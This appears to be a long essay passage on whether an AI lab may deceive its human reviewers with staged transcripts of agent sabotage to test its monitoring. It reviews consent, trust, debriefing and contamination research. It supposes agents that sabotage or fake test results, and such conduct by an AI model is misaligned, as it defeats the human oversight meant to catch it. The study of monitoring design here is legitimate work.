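Every employer uses staff for its own purposes, so the Kantian objection to using people depends on whether the lab uses reviewers *merely* as a means. *Never merely as a means* reviews two tests based on consent. Onora O'Neill's requires that the person could have consented, and Pauline Kleingeld's requires that they actually did. An announced program can pass Kleingeld's test if reviewers have freely agreed to it. The unannounced designs all fail it, whether they take up ten minutes of someone's time or a whole night. O'Neill's test is awkward to apply, because a reviewer who was asked to consent to a particular staged transcript would no longer be deceived by it, but could easily agree to a program of such tests.

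*Never merely as a means* argues that missing consent matters only if acting without it breaks a duty that consent would have lifted. That seems right for a workplace. A manager doesn't need a reviewer's consent to assign another transcript, but may well need it to lie about the reason. Whether the lab is merely using its reviewers therefore depends on what it owes them, which the trust and autonomy accounts explain more fully.

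### Where the accounts disagree

All four accounts give reasons to object to false feedback but not to an honest blind test with a willing subject. They differ on the designs in between.

Suppose one lab tells its reviewers that a batch of staged transcripts comes from a new monitor. A second lab announces in January that it will stage one emergency during the year, gets everyone's agreement, and in June stages one that keeps six people at work until morning. The first lab did hardly any harm, but a manager lied to the staff. The second lab didn't lie about what to expect, but six people lost a night's sleep. The second test is worse if we judge by harm, and the first is worse if we judge by trust or consent. A lab that checks its plans only for harm will tend to approve cover stories, because the harm from each one looks trivial.

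The accounts also disagree about whether the method of deception matters. *On the morality of deception* (1993), part of an exchange about doctors deceiving patients, sets out the two sides. The philosopher David Bakhurst held that lying is wrong because it infringes autonomy, and that other forms of deception do so equally. The reply was that lying is wrong because it endangers trust, and that other forms of deception endanger it less. A lab might try to avoid lying by putting its staged transcripts in a folder named after a new monitor and letting reviewers draw their own conclusion. This is as wrong as lying on Bakhurst's view but less wrong on the opposing view, though reviewers would probably not be much comforted to learn that only the folder's name was false. Millum accepts that trust matters, but still thinks that when a lie would be wrong, misleading someone about the same thing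 is nearly always wrong too.

### Does the reviewer's job remove the complaint?

A lab could object that this applies to ordinary employees but not to reviewers, who are paid to suspect deception. Reviewers know that an agent's transcript may not be what it seems, and in reading a staged one they are only doing the work they signed up for. Millum's account of trust offers some support, since it holds that a bluff in a game that everyone knows involves bluffing betrays no trust, because there was none to begin with. Reviewers should not be trusting the agents either.

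But reviewers do not consent to being deceived just by taking a job that involves spotting deception. Banks train tellers to recognize forged notes, yet a forger who fools a teller still wrongs that teller, because expecting an attempt is different from agreeing to it.

Even if reviewers had agreed to face deception from agents, that agreement would not extend to their employer. Poker players accept bluffs from one another, but not a dealer's lie about the stakes. Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, argues that a liar insincerely invites trust as well as deliberately saying something untrue. The sufficient conditions for a lie in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* similarly include the speaker assuring others, explicitly or implicitly, that the statement is true. A manager who explains where a batch of cases came from gives reviewers that assurance, whereas they have no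 reason to take an agent's record as an assurance of anything.

Reviewers also need to trust the lab to investigate their suspicions about its agents. A reviewer who doubts a transcript might check it against other logs, ask the engineer who runs the system or call the incident lead. If any of these might also be part of a test, the reviewer can't rely on them to resolve the doubt.

There is some evidence of how reviewers react when people they thought were on their side test them. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports a dispute between developers who review changes to the Linux operating system and University of Minnesota researchers who had studied whether deliberately flawed changes could get through. Although catching bad changes is a central part of the reviewers' work, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, wrote that the community "does not appreciate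 being experimented on." He prepared to undo 190 earlier changes from the university, a few of which turned out to be genuine fixes. Another developer, Guenter Roeck, wrote that reviewers, who had previously assumed good intentions, would now have to assume that contributions were malicious.

The researchers admitted wasting reviewers' time but said their experiment had put no bugs into Linux. The developers did not believe the university's changes were all harmless, and some of their anger was about security. The researchers were also outsiders with no authority over the review process, unlike a lab testing its own staff. Roeck's comment is still relevant to a lab because it shows that people who check others' work for a living may rely heavily on good faith.

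The job-role argument is therefore strongest for the staged transcript. A reviewer has little reason to complain that a transcript was misleading, and only a modest complaint that the lab let them assume the queue was real. The argument does not excuse a cover story or false feedback, which exploit the reviewer's trust in a manager. It also does not apply to colleagues who see the escalation on Slack, since most of their jobs do not involve suspecting anyone.

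If a lab believes that its reviewers accept secret tests as part of the job, it can say so when it hires them, which makes the program an announced one. If it also wants to lie to them, it can ask them to agree to authorized deception. The lab may hesitate for fear that reviewers who expect tests will behave differently. That is a reasonable concern about the measurement, but it doesn't show that the reviewers have agreed to be deceived.

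## Whether deception harms people, and whether debriefing repairs it

Psychologists have deceived research subjects for decades, and they have rules for doing so and evidence about how subjects react. The rules rely heavily on debriefing. An experimenter may mislead people for an hour if someone then tells them the truth and deals with any harm. A careful debriefing can usually correct a false belief, but it often does much less to relieve distress. Most volunteers do not seem to mind the deception itself, although a lab's employees may well react differently.

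### The conditions psychologists set

The usual defense of deception resembles Apollo's reason for concealing tests from reviewers. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, defenders call it a necessary evil that makes an experiment more realistic and discourages subjects from playing a role. Section 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) accepts this argument on three conditions:

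- (a) The study's likely scientific, educational or applied value justifies the deception, and no effective method without deception is feasible.
- (b) Psychologists do not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
- (c) They explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and they let the person withdraw their data.

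The code governs psychologists, not AI companies, but a lab could adopt its conditions. A seeded item would easily meet condition (b). A staged emergency might not, but it is hard to tell because the code does not define severe distress, as Miketta and Friese (2024) point out in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*.

Condition (a) is the hardest to meet, and psychologists often ignore it. *Bending Our Ethics Code* examined 120 published studies on dishonesty or on helping and sharing, all of which had lied to participants. The reviewers judged that an honest method was clearly feasible in 98 of them (82%). Only 26 (22%) offered anything resembling a justification, and only four had both a good justification and no real alternative. The paper also rejects saving time or money as an excuse. By that standard, a lab could not defend a covert test by arguing that the real queue supplies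 harmless transcripts for free. It would have to argue that an open test would produce wrong results about everyday work.

*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* argues that meeting all three conditions is still not enough, because people who do not know a study involves deception cannot decide whether they want to be in that kind of study. Authorized deception is one answer to this objection.

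The British Psychological Society has a different test, quoted in the University of St Andrews' *Deception*. Under this test, deception is inappropriate if people are likely to feel discomfort or anger, or to object, when they learn the truth. Read literally, this would rule out even a very valuable study if its subjects were likely to resent the deception, so a lab using the test would need to know how its reviewers would react.

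### Baumrind against Milgram

Much of the modern argument goes back to experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each subject to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, raising the voltage each time. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, subjects heard the actor complain of heart trouble, scream and finally fall silent, and 65% of them continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

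Baumrind (1964), in *Some thoughts on ethics of research*, argued that subjects have a right to expect some concern for their welfare from a psychologist. Milgram's article on his obedience experiment had described a subject reduced to a "twitching, stuttering wreck". Milgram replied the same year that nobody had anticipated such stress, and asked who would have objected if every subject had stopped at the first sign of discomfort. In his follow-up survey, 84% of participants said they were glad to have taken part, according to Macmillan's *The Aftereffects of Milgram's Study*. Milgram also pointed to the "debriefing" that subjects had received. According to Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, this was the first published use of the word in psychology.

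Milgram's private papers, which became available in the 1990s, badly weaken this reply. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) cites a research proposal from January 1961, months before the official experiments began, in which Milgram predicted "extreme tension" in some subjects. It also reports Gina Perry's archival finding that about the first 600 subjects left without learning that the shocks were fake. They apparently heard only that the machine's labels were meant for small animals, which implied that the victim had been in less pain than it seemed. Milgram feared that the truth would spread around New Haven and spoil later sessions. One subject later checked the obituaries to see whether the victim had died.

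Not all 600 were worried, since some had suspected a trick. But the survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Milgram sent subjects a written account after the experiments ended in May 1962, so someone who took part in August 1961 could have believed for more than nine months that the shocks were real. Subjects could have been distressed during those months and still been glad afterward that they took part in a famous experiment. An average also doesn't show how the worst-affected subjects fared. *Baumrind’s Reflections on Her Landmark Ethical Analysis of Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (2013) discusses a reassessment in which Baumrind still held that the experiments had probably done lasting harm to at least some subjects.

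### What deceived volunteers report

Milgram's subjects suffered mainly because they thought they were hurting someone. Miketta and Friese therefore distinguish between deception, harm, and deception about harm, in which researchers hide that a study may be unpleasant. Harm does not require deception. In one of Miketta's experiments, volunteers watched very disturbing film clips without being misled about anything, and they still reported after-effects three weeks later.

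Volunteers seem to tolerate mild deception well. *The Ten Commandments of Experiments* (McDermott, 2013) quotes the best-known summary, a 1988 review by the psychologist Larry Christensen. It concluded that people in deception experiments enjoyed them more and learned more from them than people in honest ones, and did not mind the deception or the invasion of their privacy. This comparison probably makes deception look better than it is, because experiments with actors and surprises may be more fun than the alternatives. Christensen also did not claim that enjoyment made deception ethical.

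Experiments can separate the effects of different deceptions more cleanly. *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* (Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson, 2013) examined misleading task instructions, false feedback and unprofessional behavior by the experimenter. The misleading instructions and false feedback did not hurt participants' mood or their trust in psychological researchers, but the unprofessional behavior did.

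*Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* reports a newer survey of 1,209 people who do small paid tasks online, many of them academic studies. Of these workers, 78% agreed that researchers should be allowed to give a false purpose for a study, the equivalent of a cover story. On average, they guessed that only about 54% of their fellow workers would agree, and those who had never been deceived themselves guessed 44%. People who earn money from researchers may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they object, so the 78% could be too high.

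The evidence on negative feedback conflicts. Boynton and colleagues found that false feedback did no damage, but in five experiments Miketta designed to threaten people's self-worth, those who received bad feedback felt worse afterward. Debriefing did not undo this, and some effects lasted a day or longer. The most likely explanation is that the effect depends on how severe the feedback is and whether people care about the ability being judged. Reviewers probably care a lot about their ability to recognize sabotage.

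### From volunteers to employees

These findings may not carry over to a lab's staff. Volunteers have chosen to be in a study, can usually leave, and may never see the experimenter again, whereas a reviewer has to keep working with the tester. A volunteer's score also does not affect their career, but a reviewer may worry about a missed case even after a manager promises that it will not count against them.

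Volunteers also know that they are in a study, even if they are wrong about its purpose. Charness and colleagues found that students objected most to experiments on people who did not know they were taking part, and an unannounced seeded item is an experiment of this kind. Employers have sometimes angered staff by sending them fake phishing emails.

On the other hand, a seeded item is much milder than most of what psychologists do to volunteers. Reviewers read one more transcript, and employees expect someone to check their work. Christensen's conclusion might hold for many reviewers who catch the seeded item, but it would be rash to extend that conclusion to those who miss it.

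The finding about unprofessional conduct is the most likely to carry over to AI evaluations, since it concerns ordinary courtesy more than experimental rules. A tester who jokes about which staff believed the staged transcript could do more harm than the transcript itself.

### Correcting a false belief

In 1976 the psychologist David Holmes published two reviews that divided debriefing into "dehoaxing", which corrects the false belief, and "desensitizing", which relieves distress. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes a longer list that also includes justifying the deception to the subject and offering to remove their data. The paper argues that debriefing cannot make deception honest, since nobody can consent retroactively.

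A recent brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*, describes a routine debriefing. Participants made gambles that supposedly affected other people's money. Afterward, the researchers told them that the stranger in the experiment did not exist and that the other recipients would not be paid directly. The researchers explained why they had lied, reminded participants that they could withdraw their data, took questions and gave them an oversight office's contact details. They then asked participants whether they had suspected the deception, and 32 of the 38 had not.

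At a lab, the tester would also have to ask what the reviewer had concluded from the staged transcript and whom they had told about it. The tester would ask these questions before discussing how the reviewer felt, what would happen to the result, and whom to contact with a complaint.

Telling people the truth does not always change what they believe. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, the first on 60 female high school students and the second on 144 female undergraduates. The subjects tried to tell real suicide notes from fakes, a task unfamiliar to them. The experimenters told each subject that she had done well or badly, regardless of her answers, and later explained that they had assigned the scores at random. Subjects accepted this but still rated their own ability partly according to the fake score. In the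 second experiment, observers who had watched the test and overheard the debriefing also kept their impression of the subject's ability.

Someone who is told they failed may look for a reason, such as having always been a poor judge of people, and that reason can still seem true after they learn the score was fake. Ross and colleagues had more success with "process debriefing", which also explained how an impression can outlast the evidence for it, and which generally removed subjects' false beliefs about themselves. Later researchers also got better results by telling people that the test was fake as well as the score.

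Greenspan and Loftus (2021) tested how specific a correction needs to be in *What happens after debriefing?* Students watched a 45-second video of a theft and then answered questions, some of which included false details, such as describing a gray jacket as red. In the first study, with 373 students, some who had received an ordinary debriefing still gave the false answers about a week later. In the second, with 439 participants, a fuller debriefing that named the false details eliminated the effect. People who received it also had a better opinion of the experience.

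A tester should therefore tell reviewers exactly which transcript was staged, not just that "some" of last quarter's cases were. Otherwise a reviewer may keep citing the staged case as evidence of how the lab's agents behave, perhaps in a meeting about whether to give those agents more freedom.

### Relieving distress

Miketta and Friese's experiments show how distress can persist after a deception is successfully corrected. In two experiments, 177 students played a simple online game of catch with two other players. Half the students received the ball twice at the start and then never again. The other players were in fact a computer program. The debriefing explained this, and the students had to confirm that they understood nobody had really excluded them.

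Excluded students were still in a worse mood than included ones, whether or not they had read the debriefing. The gap in positive mood was about 0.65 standard deviations in both cases. The gap in negative mood was 0.67 with the debriefing and 0.77 without it. The samples were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, but the debriefing clearly did not restore excluded students to the mood they would otherwise have been in. In the second experiment, 52 students answered a follow-up questionnaire, typically about 11 hours later. On a five-point scale of how much the game still preoccupied or upset them, excluded students averaged 2.0 and included students 1.6. This gap, about 0.8 standard deviations, is large for the after-effects of a four-minute game with strangers.

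Some earlier research suggests that this game hurts people even if they know from the start that they are playing against a computer. If so, the false belief doesn't cause the distress, and correcting it probably won't help much. The same would apply to a staged emergency. An engineer who worked through the night will be relieved to learn that no agent attacked the company, but will still be exhausted and will still have missed any plans for that evening.

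Miketta and Friese suggest following the correction with something that addresses the specific harm, such as asking excluded students to write about times when they felt liked, but they have not tested this. In a conference poster, *Affective Debriefing in Experimental Consumer Research Employing Deception*, Dimofte (2019) reports that information with the opposite emotional tone corrected false impressions when a factual debriefing had not. A lab might go over real cases that the reviewer handled well, provided the praise is true.

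The tester should also check whether the debriefing worked. Miketta and Friese looked at 39 studies published in 2021 that used the ball game, and none reported whether its debriefing had been effective. A tester could easily check by asking the reviewer a few days later.

### The reviewer who missed it

Ross and colleagues had invented their subjects' failures, so they could later tell the subjects that the failures were not real. A lab cannot say this to a reviewer who dismissed a staged transcript, because the reviewer really did fail to recognize the fake sabotage. The lab can truthfully say that no agent misbehaved and that nothing bad happened because of the mistake, but not that the reviewer would have caught a real case.

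A reviewer who dismissed the transcript as harmless has nothing to be upset about until the debriefing, when they learn both that they failed at their job and that their employer deceived them. *Unringing the bell* warns that people may feel foolish or betrayed when they find out they have been duped, and missing the case gives this reviewer another reason to feel foolish. A reviewer who escalated the transcript learns instead that the alarming event never happened and that they made the right call.

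Only part of that distress counts against deception. A reviewer who missed a case on an open test would also get bad news, and people are entitled to honest feedback about their work. After a covert test, the reviewer also learns that the lab secretly set up the case, and has had no chance to prepare for the result.

It is better to debrief the reviewers who missed a staged case as well as those who escalated it, and to explain to those who missed it that one miss is only weak evidence of poor ability. Leaving them out would spare them some embarrassment, but they would go on believing that the transcript was harmless and might dismiss the next one like it. Even a reviewer who catches 80% of staged cases has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of missing at least one in four. If the lab starts out thinking that a reviewer's catch rate is equally likely to be 80% or 60%, one miss raises the probability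 of the lower rate only from 50% to 67%.

The tester could also borrow from process debriefing and warn the reviewer that people tend to read too much into a single failure. The two could then go through the transcript to see what led to the dismissal. The cause may be a misleading AI-written summary or a long backlog, either of which the lab can fix.

The same caution applies to managers and colleagues, and the simplest precaution is not to tell them who missed the case. If they find out, they are in the position of the observers in Ross's experiment, whose impressions persisted even after they learned that the score was completely false. Managers' and colleagues' impressions will probably be harder to change, because this score is real.

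The right to withdraw data can inflate a lab's measured catch rate, because the reviewers who did badly are the most likely to use it. Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 52 staged cases in a year, or 81%. If the reviewers responsible for five of the ten misses withdrew those results, the catch rate would appear to be 42 of 47, or 89%. A lab could instead delete the reviewer's name and keep the result. That protects both the reviewer and the estimate, but it gives reviewers less control than condition (c) would.

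### Prompt debriefing in a small team

The APA code lets researchers delay debriefing until they have finished collecting data. That makes sense for a study with an end date, but a lab that tests its reviewers continuously would never have to debrief them, so it would need to set its own deadline. The code's 1982 version, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, gave researchers who delayed debriefing a special responsibility to make sure nobody was harmed in the meantime.

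Universities often deal with leaks by asking people to keep quiet. Erasmus University Rotterdam, for example, urges participants in its debriefing template (2023) not to discuss the study with anyone who is taking part or might do so later. This may be enough for strangers recruited online, but it is a lot to ask of someone on a team of five, who would have to hide the test from immediate colleagues.

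Prompt debriefing would soon reveal the program even if everyone tried to be discreet. If a lab stages one case a week and reviewers catch about 80% of them, the tester will hold three or four same-day debriefings in the first month. Most of a five-person team could know about the tests within weeks. Delaying the debriefing only for reviewers who missed a case would hardly help, because reviewers would catch most cases and still be debriefed immediately.

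Delaying the debriefing for everyone creates a different problem, because a reviewer who has reported apparent sabotage will want to know what came of the report. The incident lead can say that the investigation is continuing, but not convincingly for eleven months. Calling the report a false alarm would be a lie, and would also teach the reviewer that escalating correctly had been a mistake. A lab that meant only to withhold information could therefore end up lying to the reviewers who had done their jobs best. Milgram got into the same difficulty by giving subjects a second false story to protect the first.

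One compromise is to stage all the cases within a week and debrief everyone on Friday, so that nobody holds a false belief for more than a few days. The lab could fit in only a handful of cases without flooding the queue, so it would get a very rough estimate of how often reviewers catch sabotage, but it could still detect a serious failure. If reviewers normally caught half of all sabotage, they would have only a 3% chance of missing all five of five staged cases.

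Alternatively, the lab can tell staff in advance that some transcripts will be staged. A same-day debriefing then reveals only which transcript was staged, and nobody has to keep the program secret from colleagues.

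## Whether being deceived changes how people behave in later tests

Even after a good debriefing, a reviewer goes into the next test knowing that the lab stages transcripts. Researchers worry about *subject-pool contamination*, in which people who learn that testers deceived them or others stop believing what testers say and behave differently as a result. Experimental economists have all but banned deception because of this risk, while many psychologists think the risk is small. Recent experiments mostly support the psychologists, but they used strangers who took part once or twice, whereas a lab would be deceiving the same few employees repeatedly.

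### Why economists don't lie to their subjects

Economists who run experiments usually pay subjects according to their choices, and infer from those choices what people want. This only works if subjects believe the instructions. Hersch (2015), in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, gives the example of a well-known experiment with two games. In the dictator game, one person receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger in another room. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. People gave less as dictators, so the researchers concluded that fairness alone could not explain the generous offers in the ultimatum game. That conclusion would not have followed if the dictators had doubted that the stranger existed, because they would have had nobody to be fair to.

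Subjects may doubt their instructions because of another team's experiment, so no single team has much reason to protect the trust that all of them rely on. In 1984, Kim and Walker wanted to study groups of 100 people but could not afford to pay that many, so they told five subjects that there were 100. They kept the savings, while any loss of trust fell on the next researchers to use those subjects. Suppose a lie saves one team $2,000, but the suspicion it causes costs each of 40 later teams $100 in extra subjects. Researchers as a whole are then $2,000 worse off.

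The profession therefore enforces a rule against deception. Charness and colleagues note that the journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider studies that use it. In Gneezy's *Experimental methods* (2026), a former editor of the journal half-jokes that it might publish a deceptive paper but would reject every later one from the same lab. Not all reviewers apply the rule strictly. In a survey by Krawczyk, cited by Hersch, 60% of economists had reviewed a paper they considered deceptive. Of these, a third would always recommend rejecting such a paper, about half would consider the deception a major weakness, and 15% said it would make little difference.

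### Ortmann and Hertwig's case against deception

The economist Andreas Ortmann and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig have been urging psychologists to take this worry seriously since 1997. *Experimental practices in economics* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2001) presented economists' ban on deception as one of four practices psychologists could learn from. *The Costs of Deception* (Ortmann and Hertwig, 2002) described an experiment as a game in which the experimenter chooses whether to be honest and the subject chooses whether to trust. If the two meet only once, the experimenter may gain by lying, and a subject who realizes this has reason to be wary before the session starts. Every researcher benefits from subjects who expect honesty anyway, and each deception may leave fewer of them.

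Between 1998 and 2001, several psychologists argued in reply that deception had become less common, that subjects did not resent it, that suspicion barely affected results, and that researchers could not study some important questions without it. Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments* (2008) checked the first three claims against the published evidence.

Deception had declined, but not by much. In one leading social psychology journal, the share of articles using it fell from 73% in 1978 to between a third and two-fifths in the 1990s. In another, 63 of the 117 studies published in 2002 still used it. The evidence on resentment was mixed. Hertwig and Ortmann collected three groups of studies to find out whether suspicion mattered.

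The first group was 14 experiments on conformity, in which actors typically give wrong answers to see whether the real subject will go along with them. In ten of these experiments, subjects who later said they had been suspicious conformed less than the others, and where Hertwig and Ortmann could calculate the effect, it was medium to large. The other four found no significant difference. These results don't prove that suspicion caused the resistance. Independent-minded people may be harder to pressure and to fool, and people who resisted for other reasons may claim afterward that they saw through the trick.

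In the eight studies in the second group, the experimenters themselves made subjects suspicious. Telling subjects something specific, such as what the experiment was really about or that it would definitely deceive them, tended to change their behavior. A general warning that some experiments involve deception usually made no difference. Finney, one of the researchers, suggested that this was because subjects already assumed that some do.

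The nine studies in the third group compared people with different histories of being deceived. Some found that earlier deception changed later behavior and others did not, and the effect seemed to depend partly on how closely the new experiment resembled the old one. Results conflicted on the "weapons effect", the finding that the mere sight of a gun makes people more aggressive. Page and Scheidt reproduced it in only one of three experiments, and only among subjects who had been in a deceptive study within the previous month. Other researchers agreed that a subject's history could decide the result, but they suggested the opposite influence, that attempts to reproduce the effect failed because the subjects already knew about deception.

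Hertwig and Ortmann had good reason to reject the claim that suspicion is always negligible. But most of their evidence came from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, and their evidence that suspicious people behave differently was much stronger than their evidence that deception makes people suspicious for long.

They also answered the claim that some questions require deception. A defender of deception had cited an economics experiment that supposedly could not be done without it, and Bardsley then repeated the experiment honestly by telling subjects that some of the situations they faced would be fictitious, without saying which. Even so, Hertwig does not want to ban deception in psychology, according to Science News' *Lies, damned lies and psychology experiments*.

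The economist Alvin Roth replied that psychologists may have less to lose from deception than economists. Students will go on learning about famous deceptive experiments in class, so psychologists' subjects might remain wary for years even if every psychologist stopped deceiving them. It therefore matters whether merely hearing about deception affects how people behave. Ortmann and Hertwig found little evidence in 2002 that it does, but they suggested this may be because subjects are often introductory students, who have had little time to hear about it. In a survey of 242 psychology departments with subject pools, 93% recruited from introductory courses.

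### Deceiving people and inviting them back

Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested the economists' fear directly. They recruited 261 people, mostly undergraduates, at a laboratory in Berkeley that normally promised its subjects honesty. Everyone played several rounds of a game in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. All of them believed the other player was a person, but 129 were playing with a computer program that imitated people's earlier choices. The researchers told these 129 the truth while they waited to be paid. Two to three weeks later, all 261 received an invitation, under a different researcher's name, to an apparently unrelated experiment that paid $10 extra.

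Of the subjects who had been deceived, 51% came back, compared with 58% of those who had not. This gap could easily be due to chance, since with so few people the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about 5. Deceived women were much less likely to return than other women (43% against 66%), while deceived men were somewhat more likely to return than other men (65% against 48%). Only the result for women remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gneezy cites the experiment as showing that significantly fewer deceived people returned, which is true of the women but not of the subjects as a whole.

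The returning subjects made three kinds of decisions. Jamison and colleagues expected the deceived subjects to be less generous in a dictator game and less cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma, because they might doubt that the other player was real. Neither difference was significant across the whole group. Deceived subjects kept an average of $14.92 out of $20, and the others kept $14.58. In the prisoner's dilemma, 68% of the deceived subjects and 65% of the others refused to cooperate.

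The clearest difference appeared in a series of gambles included as a control, where the researchers expected no effect. Nine of the 65 deceived subjects made inconsistent choices, compared with two of the 77 who had not been deceived. Jamison and colleagues suggest that deceived people took the task less seriously. That would be worrying for a lab, but only 11 people made inconsistent choices, and the difference was no longer significant after the correction across the whole group. It could also reflect which subjects returned for the later test. When the researchers showed their results to psychologists and economists, both groups thought the data supported what they already believed.

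Barrera and Simpson (2012) repeated the experiment and lost only 8% of their subjects between the two phases, according to *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*. They found no differences in behavior. Losing so few subjects left little room for selective dropout to hide or create an effect. This makes the study better evidence than the Berkeley result for the view that one deception has little effect on how people play these games.

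### Past deception and present suspicion

Economists fear that deception makes people suspicious and that suspicion then changes their behavior. The Berkeley experiment tested whether deception changed later behavior but did not measure suspicion. In a study summarized by the Psychonomic Society, Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2020) examined all three in more than 600 participants from psychology, economics and online pools, who played the dictator and ultimatum games, among other tasks. The researchers deceived nobody. They asked participants whether they had been deceived in earlier studies and whether they had been suspicious during this one.

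People with a history of being deceived were no more suspicious than anyone else, and suspicious people played much like trusting ones. A follow-up analysis favored, by more than 30 to 1, the hypothesis that suspicion had no effect. Participants from psychology pools expressed more suspicion than those from economics pools. But economics participants expressed more than online workers, whose pools usually allow deception, so suspicion did not consistently rise with exposure to deception.

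The survey of online workers described earlier was part of a pair of experiments with 927 and 1,209 participants. The researchers told some workers the true purpose of the study, some very little, and some a false purpose. In the second experiment, a further group heard that the study was about "Juggling Clowns", which was meant to sound like a lie. The workers then reported the results of their own coin flips or die rolls for money, so they could cheat. The clown story made people more suspicious but no less honest. Workers who said researchers had deceived them before were also more suspicious, contrary to Krasnow's result, but just as honest.

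Suspicion likely mattered in the conformity experiments and not here partly because subjects who suspect that the other people in the room are actors should ignore their answers. Someone reporting a coin flip for money has no reason to care what the study is really about. Suspicion may change behavior mainly when the suspected lie affects what the person should do. The dictator game doesn't fit this explanation well, since doubts about the other player should matter there and Krasnow found no effect. But if the explanation is right, a lab should expect a larger effect than the recent experiments found, because a reviewer's decision depends heavily on whether a transcript is real.

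All of these studies rely on people to admit their suspicions. Psychologists usually ask at the end of a session, with questions called suspicion probes, and *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes* describes several problems with the method. One concern is that the question itself puts the idea into people's heads. In *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, researchers tried to produce this error by admitting the deception before asking, but people did not report more suspicion. There is more evidence that people underreport suspicion. Ortmann and Hertwig describe an experiment in which subjects left alone in a room talked to each other, discovered the deception and then kept quiet about it at the debriefing. In another, between 30% and 80% of subjects who had received information about the experiment beforehand denied having received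 it.

### Is the ban consistent?

Hersch accepts, for the sake of argument, that deception damages trust, but objects that economists forbid only some of the practices that would damage it. They ban false statements but publish experiments that mislead people in other ways. In some of these experiments, researchers gave subjects a quiz and awarded gold stars according to their answers. Subjects assumed that the stars were for correct answers, but the researchers had added up the numbers each person wrote down and, in some sessions, rewarded the highest total. Nobody had said anything false, but a subject who learned the truth would have good reason to doubt the next experimenter. If future trust is what matters, Hersch argues, economists should treat both kinds of deception alike.

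Defenders can reply that the profession has to draw a line somewhere and that the current one, between lying and misleading, may be about right. Hersch doubts that this line happens to coincide with the one between acceptable and excessive deception. A better reply is that if researchers never state a falsehood, subjects can at least rely on the literal meaning of what they hear, even if they learn to watch for omissions. Under a looser rule, they could not rely even on that. But whether people make this distinction is an empirical question, and a lab that only withholds information should not assume that they do.

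Gneezy challenges the ban by pointing to its history. Early experimental economists wanted to convince theorists that their work was rigorous and to set it apart from psychology, and Gneezy thinks economists have less need to do so now. Economists also make exceptions to the ban, such as in studies of discrimination, where they send people to pose as customers at car dealers. This wastes the time of salespeople who never agreed to take part. And many experiments have moved online, where participants also work for psychologists and probably can't tell whose rules apply.

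Gneezy would therefore keep the strict ban in physical laboratories that have built a reputation for honesty, but would let online researchers mislead people, without lying to them, if the benefits justified it. An AI lab is much more like the physical laboratory, because its reviewers know who is running the tests and will deal with them again. Gneezy considers the harm to later studies the strongest argument against deception, and that argument has not weakened for anyone who keeps using the same subjects.

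### Five reviewers instead of a subject pool

An AI lab has one advantage over a university in deciding when to deceive people. When a researcher deceives students, much of the harm falls on other researchers, but a company that deceives its own reviewers bears most of the harm itself. A head of safety who approves every test could therefore weigh what the lab learns against the trust it loses. This only works if one person approves them all. If the security team sends fake phishing emails while an outside evaluator plants transcripts, each may consider only its own results and overlook the effect on the other's tests, which is the same problem economists have.

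Universities can also replace their subjects. The Berkeley laboratory keeps two lists of volunteers and removes anyone it has deceived from the list for experiments without deception. An AI lab with five reviewers has no one to replace them with, so once debriefings had revealed the deceptive tests, it would have to keep testing people who knew about them.

The Berkeley findings about who comes back apply only loosely to employees, because a reviewer cannot ignore next week's queue the way a student can ignore an email. It may still be relevant that deceived subjects were especially unlikely to return if their payment happened to depend on the final round, when people usually earned less. Of these subjects, 40% came back, compared with 62% of those paid for the same round who had not been deceived. This result was not significant after the correction either, but it suggests that people mind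 deception more when they have also done badly. At a lab, a reviewer who missed the staged transcript would be in that position, and might ask for a transfer or put in less effort.

The reassuring results about behavior carry over poorly to lab staff for three reasons. First, they mostly concern how generous, cooperative or honest people are, while a lab wants to know how carefully its staff read and whether they escalate concerns. The online study comes closest to measuring careful reading. Workers who reported past deception were 13 percentage points more likely to remember the experiment's stated purpose. The deception may have made them more attentive, or they may have noticed it because they were already attentive.

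Second, a lab would repeat nearly the same test in the same queue. The older studies found that deception was more likely to affect later behavior when the two experiments were alike, as two staged transcripts would be. Barrera and Simpson measured behavior in only one later session, so their result cannot rule out an effect that builds up over a year of monthly tests.

Third, reviewers tell each other specific details about the tests they were given. One might say, "The one I got had an agent faking its test results," which is the kind of concrete tip that changed behavior in the experiments on planted suspicion. A general announcement that the lab sometimes stages transcripts is closer to the vague warning that usually had no effect. Those experiments are old and did not involve AI, but they give a lab some reason to think that rumors about a secret program would distort its results more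 than an announcement would.

### Distrust of the agents or of the lab

A reviewer who has been fooled by a fake transcript may look harder at the next one, which might improve their work, since reviewers are supposed to be suspicious. In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, people who saw others lie half the time were more suspicious than people who saw lies about a quarter of the time, though they did not lie significantly more themselves. Reviewers who see staged sabotage might similarly come to expect more sabotage from agents.

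But a colleague, not an agent, lied to the reviewer, using a transcript made to look like an agent's. Hersch distinguishes between subjects who discount only the kind of information that misled them and those who discount everything a researcher tells them. A lab would be content with reviewers who doubted only transcripts, but it would be in trouble if they also doubted the manager who explains a new procedure or the incident lead who tells them that an alarm is real.

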